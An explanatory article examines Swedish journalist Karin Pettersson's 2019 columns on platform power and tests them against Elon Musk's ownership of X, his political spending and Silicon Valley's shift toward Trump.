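# Karin Pettersson's columns on tech oligarchs, Elon Musk and Silicon Valley's political turn

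## Karin Pettersson and her earlier writing on platform power

Karin Pettersson (born 1975) is a Swedish journalist and the culture editor of Aftonbladet, one of the largest daily newspapers in the Nordic countries. She treats technology companies as a political issue, writing about who controls the services through which people get their news, how those services earn money, and how this affects elections and public debate. In 2019, three years before Elon Musk bought Twitter, she set out her ideas about platforms, the online services that carry other people's posts and determine how widely they are seen, in columns that focused mainly on Facebook.

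She came to the subject from political journalism. She co-founded and edited the news magazine Fokus, worked for the Social Democratic Party, and was Aftonbladet's political editor-in-chief from October 2010 to January 2018, according to Wikipedia's *Karin Pettersson*. In 2017 she held a joint Nieman Foundation and Berkman Klein Center journalism fellowship at Harvard to study how extreme right-wing and racist movements use digital platforms to reach an audience. She was director of public policy at Schibsted, the Norwegian media group behind Aftonbladet, in 2018 and 2019. During that time the world association of news publishers, WAN-IFRA (2018), elected her to chair its Media Freedom Board. She returned to Aftonbladet as culture editor in 2020 and still held the post in November 2026, when she was interviewed for Journalisten's *SR börjar betygsätta kulturen*.

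### The newspaper and its culture pages

Lars Johan Hierta founded Aftonbladet in 1830 as a liberal paper. In 1956 the press magnate Torsten Kreuger sold it to LO, the Swedish trade union confederation, and caused a scandal by selling across the political divide. *A-press med borgerliga ägare* (2024) recounts that the paper was at first supposed to stay politically independent, but then turned openly Social Democratic on its leader page and in its columns and news judgement. It now describes itself as "independently social democratic", a label that The Local's *Kvällstidningar and morgontidningar* (2022) explains to foreign readers. LO keeps 9 per cent of the shares and Schibsted has the rest. *Sweden* (Facht, Lindberg and Ohlsson, 2025) reports that the listed company Schibsted split in two in 2024 and its news business went to the Tinius Trust, a Norwegian foundation.

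Aftonbladet's leader page states the newspaper's political position. The culture pages, which publish criticism, essays and signed opinion, have a separate editor and more freedom, and their columns represent the author's views rather than the newspaper's. *Redaktionell policy*, an older statement of the paper's rules, ties the leader desk to the Social Democratic line but the culture desk only "within wide limits".

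Aftonbladet's culture section is not neutral, and Pettersson has never pretended otherwise. In an interview on her appointment, she called its pages left-wing, at a time when most others started from a liberal or conservative position, and said she wanted the section to host the left's debate on equality, climate, power and technology. *Finns det plats för kultur på kultursidan?* (Lukic and Olsson, 2020), a report for the conservative journal Svensk Tidskrift, cites the interview to support its conclusion that editors are deliberately pushing into politics. The report covers the culture pages of eleven newspapers over two fortnights in 2019 but does not measure ideological slant. Lukic and Olsson are right, however, that moving a leader-page editor to the culture desk blurs the boundary between the two. Pettersson's columns are best read as political argument from a declared standpoint.

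### Who should own the data

Pettersson's columns on technology for Social Europe, an online journal of politics and economics, begin with *Can data-labour unions break the monopoly capture of data?* (2019). The column opens at a trade union seminar in Stockholm, where a Google representative asked what the company could do to help. The union leader was already happy with Google because it had agreed to follow the Swedish model of collective bargaining. Pettersson thinks this response misunderstands how Google makes its money. The company can comply with every Swedish labour agreement at little cost, because it employs few people for its size and makes its profit from data that users hand over for free.

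Google and Facebook together earned $135 billion in advertising revenue in 2017 by using what they knew about people's behaviour to target advertisements. Pettersson argues that a "free" search or news feed is therefore an exchange in which users provide data, but no price is put on it. She draws on a 2018 paper by the technologist Jaron Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and others, who propose treating data as labour instead of as capital or a natural resource. If data is labour, some of its value should go back to the people who produce it. But data is valuable to the company only in bulk, so a single user has no more bargaining power than a single factory worker had before trade unions. The paper therefore proposes data-labour unions, which would control a platform's access to their members' data and could call a strike. To show how far off this is, Pettersson cites a group of Uber drivers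 who had taken legal action just to see the data the company held on them.

Divided among the 2.3 billion monthly users Facebook had in 2019, $135 billion comes to about $59 per person per year, before either company has paid its costs. The idea would therefore do little to raise incomes. It could do more to give people a say over what a company collects or how it rates its drivers, and the Uber case concerns that kind of influence.

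In *Politics in the age of data*, published later in 2019, Pettersson extends the criticism to her own political side. She argues that progressive parties have failed to think through three problems: a public debate driven by rage, monopolies that stifle innovation and threaten democracy, and the ownership of data. Her one exception is the Danish competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, whom she places in the liberal tradition. But she considers even Vestager's antitrust work insufficient, because the companies would still collect the wealth that data creates as rent, under rules they wrote themselves.

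Pettersson repeats the idea of data as labour and also describes an experiment in Barcelona, where the city treated data from people and sensors as a commons, open to all and free of property rights. These policies conflict, because a wage for data presupposes that the data belongs to whoever produced it, while a commons removes that claim. She treats the choice as a matter of values and ideology, so she criticises the parties for neglecting the debate but does not offer a programme they could have adopted.

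### The trilemma

Pettersson's most ambitious argument, in *The trilemma of Big Tech* (2019), follows the economist Dani Rodrik's claim that a country can combine any two of hyperglobalisation, democratic politics and national sovereignty, but not all three in full. Her trilemma is between democracy, market dominance and a business model that rewards anger.

She uses "democracy" here in a fairly narrow sense, to mean that citizens have access to information and to a plurality of sources. The business model is advertising. Advertisers pay for precise targeting, which requires data, and platforms gather data by keeping people engaged. Misleading and conspiratorial material produces the most engagement, so ranking posts by engagement promotes it. Market dominance refers to Facebook and to Google, the owner of YouTube, which were becoming a duopoly in advertising and data and were buying up competitors.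 A side effect of this dominance is that advertising money leaves journalism and whole areas lose their local news.

Pettersson says explicitly that neither dominance nor the business model is enough to harm democracy alone. If a small network ranks posts by anger, people can go elsewhere, and a giant that ranked for variety could, in theory, inform the public well. The damage comes when the companies that most people depend on all rank for engagement, which crowds out knowledge and truth. Removing either one would therefore be enough. A government could break the companies up, as the American senator Elizabeth Warren wanted, or leave them large and regulate their ranking systems, along the lines of a declaration by Reporters Without Borders that would oblige platforms to promote pluralism and let users choose how information is ordered. Pettersson admits that she is not sure how to do it.

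A break-up would help only if some of the successors earned their money in another way and people moved to them, so the business model would have to change too. Otherwise, ten companies in place of two would still sell attention to advertisers, and sharper competition for attention might make them rank posts by anger more aggressively than before. Pettersson raises a further difficulty in *Five lessons for journalism in the age of rage* (2019). She writes that Twitter is small next to the big platforms but hugely important, often destructively, because politicians, pundits and journalists gather on it. If she is right, a platform's size is a poor measure of the danger it poses.

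Regulating the ranking system looks like the better way out because it acts on the mechanism directly, but it needs a regulator who can tell a pluralistic ranking from a bad one. It also assumes that the owner is motivated by profit, as do all her columns from that year. The triangle leaves out an owner who would accept losses in exchange for political influence, and changing how the platform makes money would do little to restrain such a person.

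The trilemma depends on two factual claims rather than on logic. The first is that ranking by engagement favours anger and falsehood, and the second is that people rely on platforms for their news. Pettersson supports the first by quoting researchers, including Lisa-Maria Neudert of the Oxford Internet Institute, but gives no measurements. For the second, she states that a majority of Americans, and of people in most European countries, get news from social media. That may be true if getting some news there is enough to count, but it describes Sweden badly if it is meant to show dependence. Facht and colleagues report that on an average day in 2024 the public broadcaster Sveriges Television reached 51 per cent of the population with news, compared with 22 per cent for Facebook, 19 for Instagram and 6 for X, and that most visitors to Swedish news sites went there directly. Younger people rely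 more on social networks. The Swedish figures support Pettersson more strongly on the threat to journalism's income than on the capture of the public's attention, since platforms take most of what advertisers spend.

Pettersson concedes that racism and right-wing populism are older than Facebook and have other causes, such as inequality and the backlash against globalisation. Her argument about platforms draws on the political scientist Cas Mudde, who attributes the radical right's success less to growing demand for its ideas than to parties that supply them while subjects such as immigration dominate debate. On this view, platforms multiply the attention that such subjects get, and centre parties then copy the radical right's message. This claim is more modest than the one in the trilemma and therefore more plausible, but it is harder to test because newspapers and politicians also draw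 attention to the same subjects.

### Speech and amplification

In October 2019, Pettersson wrote about amplification, which happens when a platform's ranking system shows a post to more people than would otherwise see it. Facebook had announced that it would not fact-check politicians' statements, including their ads. Donald Trump's campaign was running an ad alleging that Joe Biden had threatened to withhold $1 billion from Ukraine to stop an investigation into a company that had Biden's son on its board. News organisations had already debunked the claim. Facebook's Katie Harbath defended the policy by arguing that political speech in a mature democracy with a free press is already scrutinised more than any other speech.

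In *Is it time to ban political advertising on Facebook?* (2019), Pettersson argues that Facebook's policy on political advertising is not neutral because provocative material gets more reach on the platform. A campaign that stokes emotion therefore gets more effective advertisements, raises more money and spends more of it with the company. Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who then spoke for Facebook, had compared its job to preparing a tennis court and leaving the game to the players. Pettersson replied that someone should make sure neither player turns up with a machine gun.

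According to the summary printed above the column, free speech does not give politicians licence to lie, or social media licence to amplify the lies. The right to speak protects people from anyone who would silence them, but it does not oblige others to distribute what they say. Without paid advertising, Trump could still have posted the allegation. He would have lost only the ability to buy an audience for it and choose that audience person by person. This also at least partly answers Harbath's point, because journalists cannot easily scrutinise a message that goes only to selected groups.

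Pettersson proposes banning all political advertising on social media, which would mean that nobody has to rule on what is true. But honest campaigns, including those of unknown challengers, would lose a cheap way to reach voters. The ban also leaves out unpaid posts, which are a harder case because platforms rank them too. Every feed has to put something first, and only a plain chronological list avoids amplifying some posts over others. A platform that ranks a post low enough has all but silenced it. The distinction between speech and amplification therefore does not settle how platforms should treat ordinary posts, and the dispute becomes who writes the ranking rules and whether outsiders can inspect them.

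### The publisher's interest

Pettersson wrote the columns on data, the trilemma and political advertising while she worked for Schibsted, a news publisher. News publishers compete with Facebook and Google for advertising. Social Europe's pages now identify her by her later job at Aftonbladet, but the byline at the joint publisher, IPS Journal's *Karin Pettersson*, gives her Schibsted post.

She had described that job the year before to Wang (2018), in *What is a Scandinavian media company's first-ever director of public policy up against?*. She said Facebook and Google were Schibsted's chief competitors, took the majority of the advertising money, and had an unfair advantage because they paid less tax. She was bringing together the people in the company who worked on tax, competition and lobbying, and she wanted the newspapers' conduct to match the message. Schibsted's board had decided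 to refuse project money from both companies, although its papers still bought advertising on Facebook and got between 4 and 8 per cent of their traffic from it. Much of what the columns recommend would have suited her employer, including tougher antitrust enforcement and a weaker duopoly. The ban on political advertising might have suited it too, if some of that money had gone back to newspapers.

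None of this bears on whether ranking by engagement favours anger. People with no stake in a newspaper can study that question, and the answer does not depend on who asks it. She also does not look like an advocate for hire, since her Harvard project on the far right's use of platforms came before the Schibsted job. Her argument that users' data is labour even works against the company, because it implies that Schibsted owes its readers something too. She comes close to saying so when she mentions that she works for a media company and uses data that it needs to build good products, but she does not draw that conclusion.

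The objection is stronger against what she leaves out, which is that publishers chase attention too. Swedish evening papers such as Aftonbladet grew on striking street billboards and celebrity news, as The Local notes. Pettersson grants that news organisations have always been good at driving engagement, but holds that ethics and purpose set them apart. She may be right, but she is an interested party and offers no evidence for the claim. A version of the same essay, *Journalism in the age of rage* (2019), ran in Schibsted's own annual Future Report. Her culture pages have since adapted to the competition. In 2024 they began putting number grades on book reviews, and she told Journalisten that engagement had gone up, that the reviews reached more young people, and that strong algorithms call for clear guidance to readers.

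### Companies and oligarchs

Pettersson does not use the word "oligarch" in any of these columns. She comes closest when she refers to the earlier period of American "plutocracy", or rule by the rich, which led to the first antitrust laws, and when she remarks that a small elite of Silicon Valley business leaders shapes whole societies by how it chooses to do business. Her subject in 2019 was the company and its incentives. Mark Zuckerberg matters in these texts because he runs Facebook, and by her reasoning a different chief executive with the same shareholders would behave in much the same way.

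Calling a technology billionaire a tech oligarch means accusing that person of turning wealth and control of communication systems into political power. Calling a country a tech oligarchy is a larger claim, that such people as a group hold decisive power over the state. It requires separate evidence that decisions went their way despite resistance from voters, courts, legislators or rival interests. A country can have oligarchs without being an oligarchy, as long as these opponents can still defeat them.

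## Elon Musk as owner of X and ally of Donald Trump

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, bought Twitter in October 2022. Pettersson had called the network small but hugely important, and her trilemma had left out an owner who could afford to run it at a loss. No signed column by her about Musk was found, though she may have written one, so this section attributes no opinion of him to her. It tests her 2019 reasoning, and other critics' charges, against his record.

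One such critic, Christian Christensen, wrote an essay for the Swedish newspaper Dagens ETC, which Common Dreams published in English as *Elon Musk Doesn't Know He's on the Wrong Side of George Orwell*. The essay presents Musk as one of the purest recent cases of economic power turned into informational, social and political power, which is close to the definition of a tech oligarch.

### The purchase of Twitter

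Musk already held about 9 per cent of Twitter when the company agreed on 25 April 2022 to sell itself to him for roughly $44 billion, according to Index on Censorship's *Elon Musk's acquisition of Twitter* (2022). In July he tried to back out. Twitter sued, and he completed the deal in late October, shortly before the case was due in court. His attempt to withdraw counts against the view that he had long planned to take over Twitter as a political weapon.

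Musk took Twitter private, removing the outside shareholders who, by Pettersson's 2019 reasoning, make chief executives behave much alike. Reuters Institute's *These reporters wrote a book on Musk's Twitter takeover* reports that he then fired 80 per cent of the workforce, closed the trust and safety team (the staff who dealt with abuse and disinformation), let racist accounts return and throttled traffic to links. He also renamed the service X. Advertisers left, and in July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Aftonbladet stopped publishing on X that September. Its news editor Karin Schmidt, not Pettersson, called it a "lost platform", according to The Express Tribune's *Sweden's leading newspaper 'Dagens Nyheter' also quits X over 'harsh climate'*.

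X's advertising shrank, but the platform still ranked posts by engagement, so weakening the business model that the trilemma blames did not remove the problem. The owner also mattered more than Pettersson's 2019 columns suggested. Twitter banned political advertising in November 2019, the policy she had just proposed for Facebook, and X lifted the ban in 2023 under Musk.

Outside investors have since returned, but with little effect on Musk's conduct on X. His AI company xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. On the eve of SpaceX's stock market listing that June, Musk was on X stoking what Axios' *Elon Musk's age of impunity* (2026) calls far-right culture wars, and investors had grown used to it. They had reason to keep their shares. SpaceX carried out 95 per cent of American orbital launches in 2025, according to an interview on "Muskism" in Verfassungsblog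 (2026), and shareholders who dislike X cannot sell their stake in it without also selling their stake in the rocket business.

### The free-speech defence

Musk says he rescued a public space. Popular Information's *Musk is a "free speech absolutist" except when he's not* records that he had recently declared himself a free speech absolutist when he announced the deal, and that he called free speech "the bedrock of a functioning democracy" and described Twitter as the digital town square. Twitter had permanently suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. The journalist Eoin Higgins, quoted in Werd I/O's *The Making of an Anti-Woke Zealot*, writes that Musk came to think the suppression of the right was also part of Twitter's business problem. If so, more openness would also have meant more profit.

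Musk had some evidence that Twitter was biased against conservatives. In October 2020 it blocked links to a New York Post story about the laptop of Joe Biden's son, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called the decision a mistake. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) followed 9,000 accounts and found that those that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in 2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality, so a neutral rule against misinformation would also have led to unequal suspensions.

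Huszár and colleagues (2021), most of them Twitter employees, reported in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* that the platform's ranking algorithm instead favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied. The study appeared before Musk owned any Twitter shares.

Racket News' *Savor the Great Musk Panic* defends Musk differently, by mocking his critics for discovering the dangers of privately controlled speech only when a billionaire they disliked took over Twitter. This criticism applies to people who had been content to let Twitter's managers set the limits, but not to Pettersson, who objected to private control of public debate in 2019, when conservatives were the ones complaining about the managers.

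Musk's free speech absolutism has had exceptions. In December 2022, Twitter suspended several journalists who had covered an account that tracked his private jet. Still, readmitting banned accounts allowed a wider range of people to speak, and a defender of free speech can welcome that without liking what they say. That argument does not justify amplification, such as showing Musk's own posts to people who never asked for them.

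### Evidence of a tilted feed

The most direct evidence that Musk has influenced the platform's ranking comes from inside the company. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had been told to raise the reach of Musk's posts after one of them drew fewer views than a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl, and that they multiplied the score of his posts by 1,000. If the report is right, Musk has changed the ranking for his own benefit at least once, but that doesn't show that he changed it for Trump's benefit.

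In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared engagement with Musk's posts and with those of other prominent political accounts. Using a statistical test, they found a jump in engagement around 13 July 2024, the day a gunman shot at Trump in Pennsylvania and Musk endorsed him. From then on, Musk's posts drew 138 per cent more views and 238 per cent more reposts than before, a larger rise than the other accounts had.

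The algorithm alone does not seem to explain those two figures. Views rose to about 2.4 times their earlier level and reposts to about 3.4 times, so reposts per view rose by about 40 per cent. If X had only shown the posts to more people, the extra viewers would probably have been less keen than the existing ones, and the ratio would have fallen. Musk's audience had evidently become more eager to repost, which is unsurprising in the week of an assassination attempt.

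The comparison between parties gives more reason to suspect a change in ranking. Republican-leaning accounts gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones, with no matching gain in reposts or likes. A ranking change could well produce that pattern, but so could a rush of curious readers, since the Republican convention opened two days after the shooting and Biden withdrew from the race on 21 July. Graham and Andrejevic could not inspect the ranking system and had limited data, because X had closed off most researchers' access. They could date a change but not identify who or what caused it.

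*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the algorithm's effect from coincidence. It randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to either a chronological feed or X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably, and more of them thought the criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable.

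Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, demoted posts from traditional news media, and led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following these activists after the switch, so their chronological feed carried much of the same material. This weakens the case for a remedy Pettersson favoured in 2019, letting users choose how a platform orders information, because the choice may change little for people who have already spent years on the algorithmic feed.

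Because participants were assigned at random, it is hard to deny that the feed changed opinions. The experiment does not show what Musk intended, since a system that ranks by engagement could favour conservative posts without anyone's instruction, as Twitter's apparently did before he arrived. It also took place a year before the endorsement, so it cannot establish what happened in July 2024. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in party identification or in hostility towards the other side. A person can keep the same party and still vote differently once immigration matters more to them than health care, but the experiment did not measure votes.

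### Money, office and the break with Trump

Musk was a late supporter of Trump. In the 2020 campaign he gave the legal maximum to a handful of politicians from both parties and nothing to the presidential race, according to The New Republic's *Silicon Valley's Selfish Embrace of Trump*. As late as March 2024, after the press reported that he had met Trump in Florida, he wrote that he was not donating to either candidate. Briefly News' *Led by Musk, Silicon Valley inches to the right* reported at the time that Biden's supporters feared he would change his mind.

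The full scale of Musk's spending in support of Trump's 2024 campaign took time to emerge. Just after the election, The New Republic's *Elon Musk Has Always Been Like This. So Has Silicon Valley* put it at more than $130 million, given through his own campaign group, America PAC. OpenMedia's *The Rise of the Tech Oligarchs Part II* later put it at over $290 million, in line with his Federal Election Commission filings, which also cover money for congressional races. Twitter had cost him about 150 times that amount. His spending was also less than 2 per cent of the roughly $16 billion that all sides spent on federal elections that year, but America PAC concentrated on the swing states, where it took over much of the Trump campaign's door-to-door canvassing.

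In June 2025 Musk wrote, "Without me, Trump would have lost the election." The Brooklyn Rail (2025) accepts this claim. The New Republic says that we will never know, which is the sounder view, because the election can't be repeated without him. The closest thing to a second test was a race for a seat on Wisconsin's supreme court in April 2025. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on it, and their candidate lost by ten points in a state that Trump had carried five months earlier.

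The money did bring Musk a government post. On his first day back as president, Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Musk led without having been elected or confirmed by the Senate. *Elon Musk uses his X ownership to be a mouthpiece* (2025), from the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, excerpts a February 2025 Associated Press report on how he used X in the job. He promoted Trump's positions to 215 million followers, called an agency he was trying to close "evil" and accused a Treasury employee, who had resigned under pressure, of a crime. The institute's director, Steven Livingston, said he could no longer tell where Musk and X ended and the government began.

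The agency, which ran American foreign aid, closed that summer. Total federal spending rose in 2025, although Musk had talked of cutting $2 trillion. He could dismantle an organisation that the president was willing to give up, but Congress controlled most of the budget.

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and within days attacked Trump's main budget bill as "a disgusting abomination". Trump threatened Musk's government contracts. Roosevelt Forward's *The Real Scandal in the Trump-Musk Feud Is Money in Politics* (2025) points out that both men were trading insults on platforms they owned, with contracts and future donations at stake, and that the feud was already cooling. Congress passed the bill and Trump signed it on 4 July. Musk announced his own party the next day but soon dropped the idea.

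This evidence bears on the charge of oligarchy and counts against it. Musk lost on the one large question where he openly opposed the president and the majority in Congress, and his power in DOGE had depended on Trump. But the government did not cut ties with him, and the threat to his contracts came to little because there was no ready substitute for SpaceX's rockets. Musk and Trump appeared together again in September 2025, Musk dined at the White House in November, and by early 2026 he was again giving millions to Republican campaigns.

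### Whims and interests

Much of Musk's conduct looks unplanned. He tried to back out of the purchase that made him a media owner, ruled out donating and then endorsed Trump four months later, and founded a party that came to nothing. The New Republic adds that DOGE was named after a joke cryptocurrency, and that he pledged $100 million to a school in Texas whose name he chose for its rude initials.

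In *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower*, Cuenca and Caro find that Musk has a consistent ideology, in which an elite of technology entrepreneurs should rule, and trace how he came to it from a more progressive libertarianism. The interviewees in Verfassungsblog see the consistency in his business instead. They reject the label "libertarian" because Musk fights rules that bind him but has sought partnership with the state since the 1990s, a pattern they call "state symbiosis". This pattern explains more of his record than the ideology does, including why he returned to Trump's side after their quarrel, which a believer in rule by entrepreneurs would have had no particular reason to do. It explains less about his ownership of X, where his politics have driven away advertisers.

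A tech oligarch does not need a political programme. If one man can change what millions of people read because his post did badly during the Super Bowl, his ability to act on a whim is part of the complaint.

The evidence is mixed on whether Musk is an exception. In a 2023 Fortune interview, *The professor who wrote the book on digital surveillance*, the scholar Shoshana Zuboff treats him as a symptom, one "information oligarch" in a system that leaves public communication in private hands. *Muskian Futurism*, a 2025 paper, describes him as the most popular spokesman for a milieu that held its ideas before he adopted them. Pettersson's 2019 columns lean the same way, since they blame incentives and hardly mention character. The tilt in Twitter's ranking supports this view because it predates his ownership. But lifting the advertising ban and multiplying the reach of his posts were his own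 decisions, and his predecessors had chosen otherwise. When Musk broke with Trump, a writer in The Brooklyn Rail asked whether the other technology billionaires would follow him into opposition. They did not, and several of them dined at the White House without him in September 2025.

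## Silicon Valley's shift to the right and the charge of oligarchy

Musk spent more and said more than the other technology billionaires who sided with Trump, but many critics accuse the whole group of oligarchy. *Why It's Time to Fight Back Against the Dystopian Tech-Trump Oligarchy* (Farkas and Mondon, 2025) argues that reactionary tech bosses have seized power in the United States. Whether that is true depends on how much power these men gained by moving towards Trump. Their reasons for moving affect how long the alliance is likely to last.

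As with Musk, no signed column by Pettersson on these leaders has been found, so the case against them comes from other writers. Her older work shows only how she approached the subject before Silicon Valley moved to the right.

Pettersson's criticism began with the companies' products. In her 2017 Aftonbladet column *Facebook Makes Money from Your Anger*, she described typing "Muslims are" into Google and getting suggestions that they repress women, are terrorists and pose the biggest foreign threat. When she tried again some months later, one suggestion had changed to "not terrorists", but seven of the eight results were still hostile. Such suggestions partly reflect what other people search for, so Google was passing existing prejudice on to more users. Silicon Valley's leaders mostly supported Democrats at the time, but on her account their companies could help the far right years before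 any of those leaders stood beside Trump.

In 2018 she and the journalist Martin Gelin published *Internet är trasigt* ("The internet is broken"), subtitled "Silicon Valley and the crisis of democracy". In another column for Social Europe, she argued that history had not ended in 1989 but returned with a vengeance, because of the deregulation favoured by the people who had announced its end. In this account, much of the blame lies with governments that chose to leave markets alone.

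### The inauguration

Cold weather forced Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025 indoors, into the Capitol Rotunda. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Musk sat one row behind Trump's children. *The Disposable Oligarchs* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, notes that this put them in front of many cabinet nominees, including Pete Hegseth and Robert Kennedy Jr. According to The Intercept (2025), Apple's Tim Cook, OpenAI's Sam Altman and TikTok's Shou Zi Chew were also watching. Several Republican governors had to watch from an overflow room.

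Amazon, Meta and Google had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Altman and Cook had given the same amount personally. The fund raised a record $239 million, and its largest donor was a poultry company, Pilgrim's Pride, which gave $5 million. Companies of every kind pay into such funds, and $1 million is trivial for Amazon, so the change in attitude is more telling than the donation. Amazon had given about $58,000 in 2017, the year Bezos's newspaper, the Washington Post, adopted the slogan "Democracy dies in darkness". By December 2024, according to The Spectator (2024), Bezos was dining at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence, and calling himself very optimistic about the deregulation to come.

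Trump seemed surprised by the attention. "They all came," he said of his visitors, naming Bill Gates among them (Salon, 2025). Gates had reportedly given about $50 million to a group supporting Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, so a trip to Mar-a-Lago was poor evidence that a visitor had changed political sides.

Besides donating, Meta changed its content policies. On 7 January Zuckerberg announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users, as X does. It loosened its rules on hateful conduct, allowing users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill, and limited its automatic filters to serious violations. It also began recommending more political posts, after several years of showing fewer. Pettersson had distinguished between speech and amplification in 2019, and the looser rules concern speech while the political recommendations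 concern amplification.

Zuckerberg said the old system had made too many mistakes and that the election felt like a cultural tipping point towards free speech. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump answered, "Probably." Trump had written in 2024 that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he interfered in that year's election. In late January, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over his 2021 suspension from Facebook.

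IWM's *Tech Bros and Total Information Awareness* claims that Zuckerberg effectively scrapped Facebook's defence against disinformation, and that conspiratorial material has since drowned out research and journalism there. The first claim goes too far, since Meta ended fact-checking only in the United States and kept its rules against fraud, terrorism and child abuse. Supporting the second would require measuring what users saw before and after the change.

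The row of billionaires in the Rotunda shows that they had access to the new president and that he wanted people to see them, but not who was using whom. Trump's threats and Meta's settlement are at least as consistent with executives acting out of fear as with executives taking over the government.

President Joe Biden had already taken the second view. In his farewell address on 15 January, he said that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America" (Poynter, 2025). *'Oligarchy 2.0'* (2025) reports that he also warned of a "tech-industrial complex", echoing the "military-industrial complex" in President Eisenhower's 1961 farewell. Biden was awkwardly placed to make this charge, because Forbes had counted 83 billionaires supporting Harris and 52 supporting Trump. Those figures show that the very rich were divided, but they do not refute him, because one donor with a platform and a government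 post can matter more than fifty who only give money.

### Explanations of the turn

Some writers think the billionaires changed their minds. The historian Quinn Slobodian, whom Jönsson (2025) interviewed, dates the change to 2020, when pandemic restrictions, the Black Lives Matter protests and walkouts by technology workers came close together. He argues that Trump's future backers concluded they faced a single radical left-wing movement. The journalist Jacob Silverman makes a similar argument in his book *Gilded Rage*. In an interview about the book, the economist Paul Krugman (2025) asks him about the "hard right turn" of Silicon Valley's biggest names.

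Silverman attributes the shift to cryptocurrency as well as grievance. Under Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, sued the crypto exchange Coinbase and several of its competitors. The industry's campaign group, Fairshake, then spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections, much of it from Coinbase, the crypto firm Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake supported candidates from both parties, which suggests that it was motivated more by business interests than by an angry turn to the right.

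Silverman's remarks are consistent with the view that technology leaders' convictions have not changed very much. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *In Silicon Valley, pure capitalism rules again*, he says they seem almost relieved to go back to being "craven capitalists", which suggests that their progressivism was a pose.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, gave his own account of the shift to the New York Times in January 2025. He described an unwritten deal that let an entrepreneur build a company, get rich, support liberal causes, give the fortune away and be widely admired. He said Democrats broke the deal, first when young employees and activists began to treat business and wealth as suspect, and then when the Biden administration went after crypto and tried to control AI. He had also objected to Biden's proposed minimum tax on people worth more than $100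 million, which would count gains on shares they had not sold.

Andreessen endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, so he did change sides. His story explains the largest companies' shift less well, because the government filed its main antitrust cases against Google and Facebook in late 2020, while Trump was president. He also treats the old deal as fair to everyone else. Pettersson's columns from 2019 in effect criticize that deal, in which progressive politicians admired the companies and let them write their own rules on data.

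Other writers deny that Silicon Valley turned much to the right. *Technofascism* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, argues that it has always had a reactionary streak. Its example from the 1990s is George Gilder, a favourite intellectual of the industry who celebrated entrepreneurs and considered feminism a catastrophe. The researcher Becca Lewis made much the same argument in the Guardian in January 2025. The investor Peter Thiel connects this history to the present. He wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and his investment firm backed the software company of Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants an unelected chief executive to run the country.

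This is a useful correction to stories of lost innocence such as The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, which begins with counterculture idealists and ends with monopolists. But the older current that George Gilder represents cannot by itself explain the recent change. When Thiel spoke at the Republican convention in 2016, few other leaders in the industry shared his position. By January 2025, many did.

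The remaining explanation is self-interest. The historian Margaret O'Mara, interviewed in *Historikern om techeliten* (Augustin, 2026), compares the technology billionaires with the American robber barons of the nineteenth century. She says they talk like libertarians who want the state out of the way, but they want to write the rules themselves. In an interview with Public Notice, the writer Jonathan Taplin puts more emphasis on fear and on an open antitrust case, and calls the result "classic crony capitalism".

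Tech leaders moved toward Trump for different reasons. The IWM essay separates Bezos and Zuckerberg, who bowed to Trump after he won, from Musk and Thiel, whom it treats as ideologues. Andreessen falls between them, since he had both a grievance and a large crypto portfolio as reasons to support Trump. The difference will matter if a Democrat wins the presidency, because those who adapted to Trump could adapt to his successor too.

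Pettersson's older reasoning is closest to O'Mara's and Taplin's, because she explained companies' behaviour by their incentives. It accounts well for Meta's handling of fact-checking. Meta announced its fact-checking programme in December 2016, when critics blamed the company for Trump's first victory, and ended it in the United States when he returned to power. The company had the same owner and business model both times, but the politicians who could hurt it had changed.

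### How wealth becomes power

OpenMedia defines an oligarch as someone who holds both government and corporate power and answers for neither. Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's shares, not most of the company as OpenMedia says, but his shares carry ten votes each and give him about 60 per cent of the total vote, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. His control of the company with a minority stake strengthens OpenMedia's point. Talking Points Memo's *Are the Broligarchs Ready to Be on the Downward Turn* (2025) refers to this control when it says "He is Facebook", and not only its chief executive.

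Few of his peers have as much control over their companies. Hoffman (2026) lists seven "tech barons" whose companies make up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Three of them, Cook, Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, were hired managers whose boards could dismiss them. Bezos had stopped running Amazon in 2021. A company's size is a much better guide to its importance to the economy than to whether the man at the top can use it for his own politics.

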